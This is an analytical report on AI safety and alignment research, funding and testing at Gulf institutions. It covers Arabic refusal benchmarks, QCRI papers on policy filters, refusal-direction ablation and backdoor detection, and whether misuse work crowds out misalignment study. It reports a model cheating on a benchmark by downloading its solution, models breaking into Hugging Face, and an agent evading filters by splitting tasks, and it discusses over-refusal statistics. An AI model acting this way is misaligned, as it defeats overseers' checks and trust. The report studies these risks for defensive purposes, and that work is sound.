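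The Arabic benchmarks also cover cases that English tests miss. In SalamahBench, Karnak 1's rate of unsafe answers on weapons rises from 42.9% in standard Arabic to 59.3% in Lebanese Arabic. Models that don't specialize in Arabic can also do worse in dialect. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 gave unsafe or controversial answers to 1.4% of all prompts in standard Arabic and 3.6% in Moroccan Arabic. These rates are low, but they come from Qwen3Guard, which is from the same model family and may rate Qwen 3.8's answers too favorably. Leading AI developers elsewhere could use these tests to find weaknesses in their own safeguards. Because their models are more capable, this may be the largest contribution that Arabic refusal research can make to preventing a catastrophe.

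Measuring excessive refusal is also useful, because a model that declines every question about viruses frustrates doctors and vaccine researchers, and its developer will be tempted to loosen the safeguards. In the Arabic Safety Index, 18.5% of Fanar's refusals had no clear safety reason, the highest share of any model tested. Developers can use harmless questions like those in MBZUAI's Arabic dataset to reduce such refusals while checking that the model still refuses dangerous requests.

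For open-weight models, SalamahBench's prompts may be more useful than its refusal scores. MBZUAI or QCRI could give the weapons prompts to a copy of its own model that doesn't refuse, and ask specialists to grade the answers. This would be a basic dangerous-capability evaluation in Arabic, but it would need some new, more technical questions, because prompts that test whether a model will answer are often too general to reveal expert knowledge. Abdelnasser and colleagues share the dataset only on request, which is a reasonable precaution.

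None of these prompt sets tests for misalignment. Wang and colleagues left out the risks of automation because they assumed that the models could only produce text, not operate other software. This was reasonable in 2023, but K2-Horizon and Fanar 2.0 can both use tools. When K2-Horizon cheated on a command-line test, nobody had asked it to do anything harmful, so there was no request for it to refuse.

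## Research papers on misalignment

Testing whether a model pursues unintended goals requires experiments other than refusal benchmarks. QCRI has recently published papers on how models refuse, how external filters can constrain them, and how training can damage them. None of the three papers is about models with unintended goals, although some of their methods would be useful for studying such models.

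The search for these papers concentrated on QCRI and did not systematically cover MBZUAI, TII or Humain, so it does not show that they publish less. MBZUAI in particular could easily have alignment papers that the search missed.

Alignment research covers several problems. Researchers who study deception, or scheming, examine whether a model hides its aims from its overseers. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task, as K2-Horizon did when it downloaded a benchmark's solution. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Researchers who study autonomous agents look for these faults in models that use tools over many steps.

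Other subjects belong partly to alignment and partly to ordinary security. Interpretability is the study of the mechanisms inside a model that produce its behaviour. Backdoors are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Unlearning removes hazardous knowledge from a trained model, which mainly helps against misuse.

### QCRI's core project and research line

The research portal of HBKU, QCRI's parent university, has an entry for a QCRI project called *AI Model Safety and Security*. The entry describes basic research on generative models that covers alignment, robustness and backdoor attacks. The project is listed as running from 1 July 2022, before ChatGPT was released, to 1 June 2026. Its award number begins with "QCRI-CORE", which suggests that QCRI funded it from its own budget.

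The abstract is one sentence long and the entry lists no publications, so it is unclear how much of the four years the project team spent on alignment, what they meant by the word, and which papers the project produced.

QCRI's wider research line has two parts, according to its *Safety and Security of LLMs*. The first aims to reduce unintended harm by making models invent fewer facts, show less bias and give answers that fit widely shared social values. The second addresses deliberate misuse by making models more resistant to attacks and monitoring them with external guardrails. The work centres on Fanar and draws on three of QCRI's research groups.

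The part on unintended harm does not cover misuse, and most of it does not concern misalignment either. A model that invents a legal case because it predicts text badly has made an error, whereas one that has the right answer but gives a false one to get a better score has a different fault, which better factual training might not fix. Marking answers only as right or wrong does not distinguish between these faults.

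Much of this research comes from cyber security. QCRI lists its testing platform, aiXamine, alongside projects on industrial control systems and financial fraud. This background probably influences which questions the researchers ask. Most security work aims to protect the model from outside attackers, while alignment researchers have to consider that the model itself may be working against its operators, even when nobody has attacked it.

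### Filters that enforce a written policy

*PAM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind FanarGuard, gives the clearest account of what "alignment" means at QCRI. It observes that language models remain vulnerable to misalignment and jailbreaks, and proposes a better moderation filter as a defence. The paper considers a model aligned if its answers comply with a policy written by a developer or user. Three of the four authors work at QCRI and the fourth at Qatar University.

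Their method turns a policy into training data for a filter:

- A language model takes each rule in the policy and writes instructions for generating test questions, on average 17 sets of instructions per rule.
- Several models write the questions, and another model corrects the unclear ones.
- Ordinary models answer in ways that follow the rule, and models without safety training supply answers that break it, because ordinary models often refuse to.
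- A panel of models scores every answer from 1 (a severe violation) to 5 (full compliance), and the filter learns to predict the average score.

The team tried this with 17 rules. Eleven concern cultural and personal values, such as religion and diet, and only three concern general safety. The rest cover neutrality and advice in fields such as medicine and finance. A model could count as misaligned in this sense for recommending beef stew to a vegan.

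The filter seems to work well. Fatehkia and colleagues built it on a model with 2 billion parameters and tested it on four sets of human-labelled answers, covering content for children under 13, vegan diets, cultural alignment and medical advice. On average, its scores agreed with the human labels almost as closely as the annotators agreed with one another (0.624 against 0.630, where 1 is perfect agreement). It also ran 5 to 100 times faster than models that process the whole policy again for each decision.

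An external filter has an advantage against misalignment because it does not rely on the good behaviour of the model it checks. PAM also accepts any rule written in ordinary language, so an operator could, for example, forbid an agent to use passwords it happens to find.

But PAM scores a question and an answer. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they did harm through a series of many steps, so a filter would have needed to read a record of their actions. It would also need training examples of such violations. Models without safety training readily produce rude or dangerous text, but getting them to produce convincing examples of an agent concealing what it is doing would be much harder.

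### What happens inside a model when it refuses

QCRI's closest work to alignment research is an interpretability paper. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier finding that a single direction inside a model controls whether the model refuses a request. All five authors work at QCRI.

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The team took 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted the second average from the first. Scaled to length 1, the result is a refusal direction, *r*. To make the model refuse more, they added some of this direction to an activation *x*:

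*x*′ = *x* + *αr*

A larger *α* means a stronger push. To make the model refuse less, they removed whatever part of the activation lay along that direction:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*

They did this for 11 kinds of prompt. Six involve safety or content policy, including hate speech and help with crime. Two cover requests that the model cannot fulfill or that treat it as a person, and two are too vague or incomplete to answer. The last is harmless prompts that a model may refuse by mistake.

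In Google's Gemma 2, most pairs of the 11 refusal directions were roughly 53 to 66 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6). The directions should have been nearly identical if refusal had a single mechanism. The safety directions resembled one another more than they resembled the directions for vague or impossible requests.

Yet pushing along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues tested this on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. As they increased *α*, the model refused more prompts in both groups. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information.

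Two facts help reconcile these results. First, two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, so directions with a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 have a good deal in common. Second, the model refused almost everything at the strongest settings, which makes differences between the directions hard to see. The team also tried weaker settings, and the directions for vague and impossible requests took effect somewhat more gradually.

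When the team removed the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the vague or impossible ones. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusals much more broadly.

The team looked for the source of the differences using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation down into a small number of active features. They searched for features that were active more often when the model correctly refused than when it correctly complied. Many of these were common to several kinds of refusal, and others were specific to one kind or style.

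This matters for alignment research because two interventions can produce the same behaviour but leave the model with different internal features. For example, someone who trained a model to stop lying could not tell from its answers alone whether the training had removed the tendency or only hidden it.

Finding a deception direction would be harder than finding a refusal direction. Researchers can easily make a model refuse and use a classifier to label its responses. To contrast honest with deceptive activations, they would first need reliable examples of a model deceiving someone, and would have to rule out that it was simply mistaken.

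The method is more immediately useful for dangerous-capability evaluation, because QCRI could use it to remove Fanar's refusals before testing what information the model can provide. Joad and colleagues tested versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so QCRI would have to repeat the procedure on Fanar's 27-billion-parameter model.

### What aiXamine found about training

aiXamine is mainly a testing platform, but QCRI also uses its results to study why models differ. The 2026 edition of *aiXamine* covers 121 models and more than 5,000 test runs. All four authors work at QCRI.

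Their most striking result concerns distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. The team compared two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, with distilled versions of each. Some of the distilled versions were trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In the worst case, one of these scored 2.6 out of 100 for handling adversarially altered text, compared with 56.9 for the original.

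The team attributes this to training that taught the distilled model to copy its teacher's exact outputs but never corrected it on its own answers, leaving the model overconfident and sensitive to small changes. Another distillation method, which the team says retained such correction, did much less damage and improved the score of Alibaba's model.

They checked the explanation by comparing activations on 50 altered prompts. The versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had an average similarity of less than 0.1 to the original models. The versions distilled by the other method scored 0.83 for Meta's model and 0.53 for Alibaba's.

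A simpler explanation for a score as low as 2.6 may be that the distilled model often failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because it started reasoning at length instead. The tests ask questions with only a few possible answers, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, so guessing would score far higher. This explanation would also fit the activation results, since the team measured them just as the model was about to respond. Either way, developers have good reason to retest a reasoning model after distilling it, though the result is evidence only about the model's reliability, not its goals.

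In a finding that bears more directly on alignment, a model's resistance to jailbreaks varied with the type of attack, with an average gap of 47 points between its best and worst categories. The team compares this to overfitting, where a model learns its training examples without learning the general rule. The gap could also arise because some attacks are harder to resist. If the team is right, though, safety training teaches a model to decline familiar kinds of request, and developers should not expect it to produce good behaviour in situations unlike those in the training data.

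The team also finds that safer models tend to refuse more harmless requests, and calls this a "safety tax". The correlation between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless prompts is fairly weak, at −0.39, so one accounts for about 15% of the variation in the other. Developers seem to have a lot of room to improve either without harming the other.

aiXamine's growth shows where QCRI has put its effort. The first edition of *aiXamine*, from April 2025, had eight categories and tested just over 50 models. By August 2026 the platform had added a category, and it was for jailbreaks. The platform has no category for deception or for autonomous behaviour.

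Adding a misalignment test to aiXamine would take more than another set of prompts. It evaluates only a model's outputs, and it leaves the providers' content filters on to test what users encounter, which is sensible for someone choosing a chatbot. But a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could get an excellent score, and many of aiXamine's prompts come from public datasets that a model may have seen in training.

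### Backdoors and models that wait

Backdoor detection is QCRI's oldest work in this area and, in one respect, the most relevant to misalignment. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, and then does what an attacker wants. A deceptive model would also look normal in most tests and misbehave only when it detected an opportunity.

QCRI's *AI Security and Privacy* says that the group wants black-box detection methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. A team that included Dorde Popovic, a QCRI research assistant who later worked on aiXamine, won second place and an award for data efficiency in a detection contest at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, according to HBKU's *Dorde Popovic*.

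*DeBackdoor* (2025) illustrates how a black-box detector can work. The defender has a single suspect model and little data, and must decide whether the model is safe before using it. The framework proposes a trigger, measures how well it pushes the model towards a particular wrong label, then alters the trigger and repeats. It searches by simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre one. A trigger that works on most inputs is strong evidence of a backdoor.

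The framework outperformed existing detectors in tests with eight kinds of attack, five model architectures and five datasets. Some of those detectors had advantages it lacked, such as access to more data or to the model's internals.

A deceptive language model would be difficult to find this way. *DeBackdoor* looks for a change to the input that produces a specific label, whereas a language model produces free text, and the harmful output could take countless forms. The trigger could also be a situation, such as having access to a company's servers with no sign of monitoring. A small pattern in the input would not reproduce that situation, so a tester would have to build it, as in the honeypots that Barnett and Thiergart describe.

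QCRI could run a modest version with Fanar. It could give the model a task, tools and an easy way to cheat, then vary whether the instructions mention that someone will check the work. If Fanar cheated more often when the instructions didn't mention a check, that would be evidence of misalignment. The experiment would need careful design but not much computing power.

### What a count of papers would show

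The number of alignment papers credited to QCRI depends on how alignment is defined. None of the three recent papers qualifies under a strict definition, which requires a study of a model pursuing unintended ends. The refusal paper qualifies if interpretability with a safety purpose is enough. All three qualify if the definition includes filters and general safety tests. None of them covers reward hacking, emergent misalignment, unlearning or autonomous agents.

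Counting papers by affiliation has a similar problem, because authors report their own affiliations. Several of the MBZUAI researchers behind Do-Not-Answer also list the company LibrAI, so a count by institution could credit the paper to both. A count by country could give the Emirates as much credit for a paper with one Emirates-based author among twenty as for a paper that MBZUAI led. QCRI clearly led its three recent papers and presumably paid for most of the work, since nearly all the authors are its employees, though outside grants may have contributed.

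Publishing a paper also does not commit an institution to using it. At QCRI, research and product are closely linked, because the three QCRI researchers who worked on *PAM* also created FanarGuard, which is now part of Fanar. At a university the size of MBZUAI, a professor could publish excellent work on deception without anyone at the Institute of Foundation Models applying it to K2. K2's release documents are therefore better evidence about the model than a publication count.

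MBZUAI's model builders made one small measurement of reward hacking when they had a judge check K2-Horizon's command-line attempts for cheating, presumably to protect the benchmark score. They could turn the check into alignment research by testing what makes the model cheat more often, and whether training it not to cheat on one kind of task carries over to others. They have a practical reason to do so, because they trained K2 Think with rewards for correct answers, and a model trained that way can learn to exploit flaws in how its answers are checked.

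In April 2024, Adel Bibi gave a seminar talk at MBZUAI on robustness, fairness and the theoretical limits of some alignment techniques (announced in MBZUAI's *AI Safety Research*, 2024). The talk shows some interest in alignment, but it is weak evidence that the university's own staff do research on it.

### Stated views on extreme risk

In *Walking the line* (2024), an article on MBZUAI's website, Yuxia Wang, the lead researcher on Do-Not-Answer, said that the consequences of an unsafe language model were still somewhat limited. She expected things to become more dangerous once models passed their output to agents that can act in the world. Wang was a postdoctoral researcher at MBZUAI at the time.

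She was mainly concerned that a model might fail to recognise a dangerous prompt and an agent would then act on the answer, which is closer to misuse than to misalignment. But the change she described has since reached her university with K2-Horizon.

Timothy Baldwin, whom MBZUAI described as provost in August 2024, and Preslav Nakov, then a department chair, also co-wrote the Do-Not-Answer paper, which calls for dangerous-capability evaluations. A line in a paper with several authors is weaker evidence of a leader's priorities than a speech or a budget.

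Wang's remark and the Do-Not-Answer paper cannot be taken as the views of Eric Xing, MBZUAI's president. His position on extreme risk is unclear, as are those of the heads of TII, Humain and QCRI.

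## Funding, staff and state testing bodies

Public funding for AI safety in the Gulf goes mostly to "responsible AI", which usually means fairness, privacy and accountability. The most prominent funder is a foundation that Microsoft and G42 set up with MBZUAI and announced without a budget. The Emirates has done more on testing, opening a national laboratory in May 2026 to certify AI systems, but the listed tests focus mainly on computer security.

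### The Responsible AI Future Foundation

G42 and Microsoft launched the Responsible AI Future Foundation in Paris in February 2025, with MBZUAI as research partner. G42 assigned the foundation research work, including safety methods, ways to reduce bias and tools for explaining a model's decisions. It also assigned governance work, including risk assessment models, external ethics boards and technical audit tools.

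The announcement mentions neither alignment research nor dangerous-capability evaluations, although the first could count as a safety method and the second could be part of a risk assessment. The usual meaning of "responsible AI" does not suggest that they were priorities. Essaid (2026), in *G42 and Credo AI partner to embed 'Responsible AI' across Global South*, explains that in practice it means testing algorithms for discrimination, protecting personal data, making decisions explainable and deciding who is accountable for them. His definition also includes preventing "unsafe automation", which is the closest it comes to loss of control.

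The best indication of the foundation's size is its plan to employ 15 research professors from MBZUAI, reported in *Abu Dhabi’s G42 and Microsoft launch Responsible AI Foundation* (Rose, 2025). MBZUAI had 116 faculty members a year later, so this would be about 13% of them. That would be a serious commitment if the professors worked for the foundation full-time, but it could mean much less if they only took on an additional title.

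Laura Haaber Ihle, the foundation's first hire, told Rose that the investment was "unparalleled" but gave no figure. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (October 2025) predicts that the foundation will be one of the world's largest responsible-AI research institutes by funding, staff and research output. It is unclear whether this has happened, or whether the foundation has awarded any grants.

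G42 also says the foundation is independent of its founders, but the launch announcement named Inception, a G42 company, as programme lead. If the foundation tested Jais 2 for dangerous capabilities, it would be judging the work of its programme lead and research partner. This arrangement may have changed since the launch. Outsiders would need to know who appoints the foundation's board and controls its money before relying on its independence.

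Later descriptions of the foundation put more emphasis on helping governments adopt AI. In *Advancing Sovereign AI Across the Global South*, Shields describes its mission as helping every nation benefit from AI on its own terms. The first phase focuses on providing knowledge to governments. Safety guardrails are one part of her planned package, which also includes data pipelines and delivery partners.

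In September 2026 the foundation signed a partnership with the Emirates Foundation, an Abu Dhabi philanthropic organisation. The National's *Emirates Foundation links up with Responsible AI to harness the tech* (2026) reports that they will work on skills, responsible AI in practice and help for communities in need, but does not give a funding figure. None of the partnership's stated aims concerns dangerous capabilities or misalignment, though research may have continued with less publicity.

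Richard Morton, a senior adviser to MBZUAI's president who was at the launch, did not seem worried about extreme risk. He told Rose that people feared AI largely because they knew little about it, and called it "a really fantastic calculator at this moment". He said this 19 months before MBZUAI released K2-Horizon, and the president and the foundation may not share his view. But someone who holds that view would have little reason to fund research on models that pursue their own goals.

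### Other grants and research budgets

MBZUAI's clearest public grant is for language research. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, gave $1 million to a project led by Thamar Solorio, a professor of natural language processing (WAM, 2026). Her team will develop methods for Middle Eastern and North African languages that need less hand-labelled data and less computing power. The results might eventually help build better safety tests in Arabic dialects, but that is not the grant's purpose.

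ADIA Lab, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, also funds work on what it calls trustworthy AI. In its 2026 *Request for Proposals*, the lab asks for systems that are transparent, robust and economically interpretable. One research area in the call covers models of trade and monetary networks, the use of AI to study economic crises, and AI agents that simulate economic data. The call is for economic applications, not alignment research, though a researcher could study how such agents go wrong.

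Emirati philanthropists have at least recognised a need for outside testing. Khaleej Times' *61% of the world’s venture capital now goes to AI* (2026) describes a white paper from the Emirates Foundation, the office of a UAE special envoy and the consultancy Oliver Wyman. The white paper lists independent evaluation among the things that philanthropy should fund because companies and governments will not. Since it is about bringing AI to poorer countries, it may mostly mean checking whether a tool works in a clinic or a school. It recommends this funding but does not provide any.

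Grant announcements are a poor guide to total spending because these institutions can pay for safety research from their own budgets. QCRI appears to have done so with its core project on model safety. A list of grants would not include salaries at TII or Humain, or computing time that MBZUAI gave its own researchers. The lack of a public alignment grant is therefore weaker evidence of low spending in the Gulf than it would be in a country where researchers depend on outside money.

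Qatar's main public research funder is the Qatar Research, Development and Innovation Council, and Saudi Arabia has a similar body, the Research, Development and Innovation Authority. It is unclear whether either has funded alignment research. Finding out would require checking their awards project by project, because a grant for "trustworthy AI" could pay for work as different as medical imaging and research on deception.

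Gulf governments could also fund research elsewhere. The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million for alignment research. The backers it named at the launch included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. None was from the Gulf, though a Gulf funder may have joined later. Saudi Arabia could afford to match the original fund, which equals about 0.05% of the more than $40 billion that PIF has allocated to AI ventures.

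### Safety staff

In May 2025 MBZUAI said that its Institute of Foundation Models had a team for safety systems. The team's membership, size and publications are unclear. Its name suggests that it works on safeguards, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring, but it could also study misalignment.

The institute's models provide some indirect evidence of the team's work. The institute released K2 Think four months after MBZUAI mentioned the team. It tested the model on 23 safety benchmarks but did not report any safety material in its training. If the team worked on K2 Think, it seems to have done more to test the model than to shape it. The institute gave K2-Horizon refusal training and tested it on malicious agent tasks, which suggests it put more effort into safety in the following year. A list of contributors showing who did this work and whether they could delay a release would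 be more informative than the team's name.

QCRI's three recent papers on refusal, policy filters and aiXamine give a rough estimate of its staff in this field. They list QCRI employees as authors 12 times, but some people may appear more than once, so the total is between five and 12 people, who probably have other duties as well. This is a respectable group for an institute of QCRI's size. It is large enough to run a set of hazardous-biology questions with some outside help, but not to staff a separate evaluation department.

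Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond* lists AI safety and evaluation among TII's areas of work but doesn't name a team or a test. Ray O. Johnson, then TII's chief executive, said Abu Dhabi had concentrated on "safe, transparent and sovereign" research from the start. TII evaluated Falcon-H1R's safety before its release, but it is unclear whether this was done by a dedicated group or by a few model builders working on it briefly. Humain's safety staffing is also unclear.

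G42 has described its own organisation in much more detail in an October 2025 document, the first of its planned transparency reports. A responsible-AI team assesses risks and advises product teams, and is supposed to include ethicists, lawyers, policy specialists and technical researchers. One committee, which may be the Frontier AI Governance Board under a new name, evaluates frontier and other sensitive uses of AI. A separate review committee examines AI products before development and deployment and can halt a project in extreme cases.

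These arrangements were still partly new. G42 describes the executive council above the two committees as "ready to actively engage", which suggests it had done little by then. G42 says the review committee has no conflicts of interest with product teams, but the committee, like the governance board, is part of the company.

The review committee matters for MBZUAI because it covers all G42 companies, including Inception. It should therefore have reviewed Jais 2 if it was operating in time.

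### The National AI Test and Validation Lab

The UAE's Cyber Security Council, which sets national cybersecurity policy, announced the National AI Test and Validation Lab on 4 May 2026. The Lab was already operating by then. The Council's partners in the Lab are Cisco, an American network company, and Open Innovation AI, an Emirati company that makes software for managing AI computing. The Lab serves government bodies, operators of critical infrastructure, industries such as banking and healthcare, and Emirati AI developers who want to show that their products meet national requirements.

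WAM (2026) lists six areas of assessment:

- Model security covers a model's robustness and safety.
- Threat defence covers jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the system reads.
- Data integrity covers leaks and risks to privacy.
- Supply-chain security covers whether a model and its weights are genuine and unaltered.
- Agent autonomy covers the risks that arise when an agent uses software tools.
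- Regulatory compliance covers Emirati rules on AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity.

The list does not include biological or chemical risks, but the Lab could add them under "safety" without changing its published scope. A jailbreak test might include a request for help with a nerve agent, but that would test only whether the model refuses.

The Lab does not mention loss of control either, although it does mention agent autonomy, which is closely related. An evaluator could base a test on K2-Horizon's cheating by leaving an access token where an agent would find it, telling the agent not to use outside sources, and checking whether it used the token anyway. But if the Lab tests only whether an attacker can take over an agent, it would miss an agent that broke the rules on its own.

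The Lab aims to assess systems against four sets of published guidance. ISO 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and it mainly covers procedures rather than a model's abilities. MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques attackers use against AI systems. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, gives organisations a voluntary process for finding and reducing risks. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes lists of common weaknesses in language models and agents.

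None of the four sets a capability threshold for biological weapons. NIST's companion document on generative AI lists information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a risk, so the Lab could use it to justify such tests. But the announcement mentions only the main framework.

A system that passes receives a national certification mark, which is meant to assure regulators, operators and citizens that the system is secure and verified. The announcement does not specify the pass mark, how long a certificate lasts or whether a developer needs one before selling to the government. Abed Benaichouche, chief executive of Open Innovation AI, said that testing once is not enough because models change and new attacks appear every week, which implies that certificates should expire.

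Certification would also work differently for open-weight models. The Lab could certify a hospital's version of Falcon together with its filters and access controls, and patients would learn something useful about that hospital from the mark. The certification would not apply to a retrained copy of the model.

Benaichouche expects the Lab to analyse tens to hundreds of thousands of agents a year. At 100,000 a year, it would analyse about 270 a day, so most of the testing has to be automatic. Automatic testing makes sense for finding leaks and known weaknesses in ordinary business software. Dangerous-capability evaluations take specialists' time, so the Lab would need different staff for them and probably a separate programme.

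In a press release carried by Zawya, the partners describe the Lab's assessments as independent. The assessments may well be independent of the developers, but Cisco and Open Innovation AI supply the testing software and also sell AI security products, so they could benefit if the Lab's tests favoured their approach. The government would also be involved in both testing and development, since a national body would judge models from state-backed developers. It is unclear whether the Lab has tested Falcon, K2 or Jais, or whether it would publish the results if a model failed.

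### Al Bannai's call for independent checks

Faisal Al Bannai, who heads TII's parent council and advises the UAE's president, argued for outside testing at a conference in Abu Dhabi on 6 October 2026. He said that nobody would slow down, so the practical question was how governments and independent bodies should test frontier models as they improve. According to Khaleej Times, he said the organisation that builds a model should not be the only one to declare it safe. He called for independent reviews, common benchmarks and standards that change with the technology.

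TII had not published its promised safety framework by December 2025, and it is unclear whether outsiders tested any Falcon model before release.

Al Bannai also wanted scrutiny to depend on how people use a model. An AI that writes emails would need less checking than one that makes decisions in a hospital or controls traffic. This rule is sensible for accidents, where the harm depends on what the system controls, but it works less well for misuse. Someone at home who asks an open model for help making a virus is using an ordinary chatbot, which would receive little scrutiny under his rule even if the model contained a great deal of biological knowledge.

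The interviewer, CNN's Becky Anderson, asked how checks could work when a government invests in, regulates, buys and builds AI at the same time. Al Bannai acknowledged the tension but said governments could not wait for a perfect system. That is a fair reason to start testing now, but for TII's own models, a tester from outside the Emirati government would address Anderson's concern better than the national Lab could.

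### AgentGuard

At the same event Al Bannai disclosed that TII was developing AgentGuard, a product meant to stop AI agents from doing things they should not. He described it as a layer of "circuit breakers" and filters. He admitted it would not catch every failure but thought it was better than nothing.

Little else is public about how AgentGuard works, when TII will release it or how well it performs. Al Bannai's description suggests a program that sits between an agent and its tools, checks each proposed action and blocks the dangerous ones. But "circuit breaker" can also refer to a training method that interrupts harmful processing inside a model. That method would require access to the model's weights, whereas an external filter could work with any agent.

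TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, has made comments that fit the external design. She said an agent without real-time monitoring is effectively malware, according to Khaleej Times' *AI agents could be tricked into accessing sensitive UAE government data* (2026). She also called for clear digital identities for agents and controls on what they can access and run. She was speaking about agents in general, so her remarks may not describe AgentGuard's features.

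TII would have a customer nearby in Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement, which is adding monitoring, audits and the ability to shut down a misbehaving model across more than 50 government entities. Najyb Al Maskari, who runs the department's cybersecurity operations, was most worried about attackers who trick an agent into sending them financial records or money. That is misuse, but the same controls could help with misalignment, because a filter can block an unauthorised payment whether the idea came from an attacker or the agent itself.

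AgentGuard could become TII's most relevant work on loss of control. To show that it works, TII would need to report how many harmful actions it blocks, how many legitimate ones it blocks by mistake, and whether a capable agent can get around it. The last test matters most for misalignment, because a misaligned agent might evade the filter by splitting a forbidden task into steps that each look harmless.

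### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and international networks

It is unclear whether Saudi Arabia or Qatar has a counterpart to the Emirati Lab. The most likely host in Saudi Arabia would be the Saudi Data and AI Authority, which has published AI ethics principles. In Qatar it might be the National Cyber Security Agency, which has issued guidelines on using AI securely. Either agency could be testing models privately, but these documents are not evidence that it is.

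No Gulf state was among the ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which launched in November 2024 to share methods for testing advanced AI. A Gulf state may have joined since. The Emirati Lab would be an unusual member with its current scope, because institutes such as the UK's test whether leading models can help people develop biological and chemical weapons. The Lab could still learn from their methods, and QCRI or MBZUAI could offer the network expertise in Arabic testing.

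Saudi Arabia and the Emirates also nominated representatives to the expert panel that advised on the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. The report covers biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, so officials in both countries had access to a detailed account of these risks before Humain existed.

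## Whether misuse safety crowds out misalignment work

The four institutions have published far more about harmful requests and offensive content than about models that pursue unintended goals. Work on content may have crowded out misalignment research by taking money, staff or attention it would otherwise have received, but the publication record would look the same if nobody there had ever planned to study misalignment. If a funder paid for content filters separately, that would free researchers to study misalignment only if crowding out is the cause; otherwise, the funder would just get more filters.

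### What the argument assumes

The crowding-out argument has three premises: an institution's safety work draws on one limited pool of people and money, most of that pool goes to misuse and offensive content, and some of it would otherwise go to misalignment.

Misuse and misalignment work most plausibly compete for the same limited resources at QCRI, where few people work on safety. A researcher who spends a year building an Arabic filter has no time that year to study deception by models. Humain and MBZUAI have more money, although they may still be short of specialists.

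Whether there is one pool also depends on what an institution means by safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contrasts a broad conception of AI safety, covering many kinds of harm from AI, with a "Catastrophic Conception" that is only or mainly about catastrophic harm. An institution with the broad view might fund a filter for religious offence and a study of deception from the same budget, so the two would compete. An institution with the narrow view would probably leave the filter to a product team.

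The published work supports the premise that most of the effort goes to misuse and offensive content, but much of that effort is cultural alignment, including a large part of QCRI's work on policy filters and of the safety training for Jais 2. The safety chapters for K2 Think, Jais 2 and Fanar 2.0 report no tests of biological or offensive cyber capability, which would be the most important work on misuse. If content safety has displaced anything, it may have displaced serious misuse testing as well as misalignment research.

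The hardest premise to check is how much misalignment work an institution would do if it did no misuse work. If misuse work crowds out misalignment work, the institution would do more misalignment work without it. If misuse work helps misalignment work, the institution would do less. If the institution simply neglects misalignment, it would do none in either case. Outsiders can at best observe how much misalignment work the institution does now, and a low amount is consistent with all three explanations.

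### Evidence that could separate crowding out from neglect

Budgets would help show whether crowding out occurs if they covered several years and divided safety spending by purpose. If total spending stayed flat while a filter project grew and alignment research shrank, that would suggest crowding out. Staff moves could show the same thing on a smaller scale. Rejected proposals would be the best evidence because they show that someone wanted to do the work. A rejection would point to crowding out if the manager's reason was that the team had to finish a filter, but to neglect if the manager called the subject irrelevant.

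Almost none of the evidence needed to answer this question is public. We found no budget that divides safety spending between misuse and misalignment, and no rejected proposal, at any of the four organizations. The closest we found to a staff move between the two areas is Dorde Popovic's shift from backdoor detection to aiXamine at QCRI, but one person's career is very weak evidence.

Two small pieces of evidence from MBZUAI count against crowding out. Wang and colleagues left the risks of automation out of Do-Not-Answer, citing scope rather than resources. Between K2 Think and K2-Horizon, the university's model builders did more work on misuse and also began checking whether the model cheated on a benchmark. A growing budget could explain both increases, so this doesn't rule out competition between the two kinds of work.

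### How common a focus on misuse is

Developers elsewhere also concentrate on misuse. The latest edition of METR's comparison, from December 2025, includes twelve published frameworks. All twelve cover some form of misuse, and eight also cover autonomy, automated AI research or loss of control.

| Threats listed in addition to misuse | Developers |
|---|---|
| Misalignment or loss of control, by name | Google DeepMind, Naver, xAI |
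| Autonomy or automated AI research, but not misalignment or loss of control by name | Anthropic, OpenAI, Magic, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Discrimination, among other harms | Cohere, Nvidia |
| None | Meta, G42 |

G42 is therefore in a minority, but with Meta for company. TII has no row because it had not published a framework.

The count of eight overstates how much attention misalignment receives. A model that automates AI research could be perfectly obedient, and several developers worry mainly about who would use it. In the passages METR quotes, Google DeepMind describes the risk from automated research as misuse, and Amazon worries that it could speed up work on weapons and cyberattacks. Magic's threshold for self-replication applies to a model that someone has prompted to copy itself.

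The three developers that name misalignment or loss of control don't all address these risks in depth. One of xAI's conditions for releasing a model is that it lies less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure, which is a very low bar. Google DeepMind's approach is more serious, though the company calls it exploratory. It tries to identify when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can no longer rule out the model undermining human control.

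Four of the six frameworks with every element METR looks for cover autonomy, automated research or loss of control, and so do four of the other six. The comparison therefore doesn't show that developers with the most thorough frameworks for misuse neglect loss of control, which might be expected if misuse work generally crowded out misalignment work. This is weak evidence, because there are only twelve frameworks and a list of threats doesn't show how a developer spends its research budget. For example, Anthropic's row does not name misalignment, but Anthropic was one of the backers of the UK's Alignment Project.

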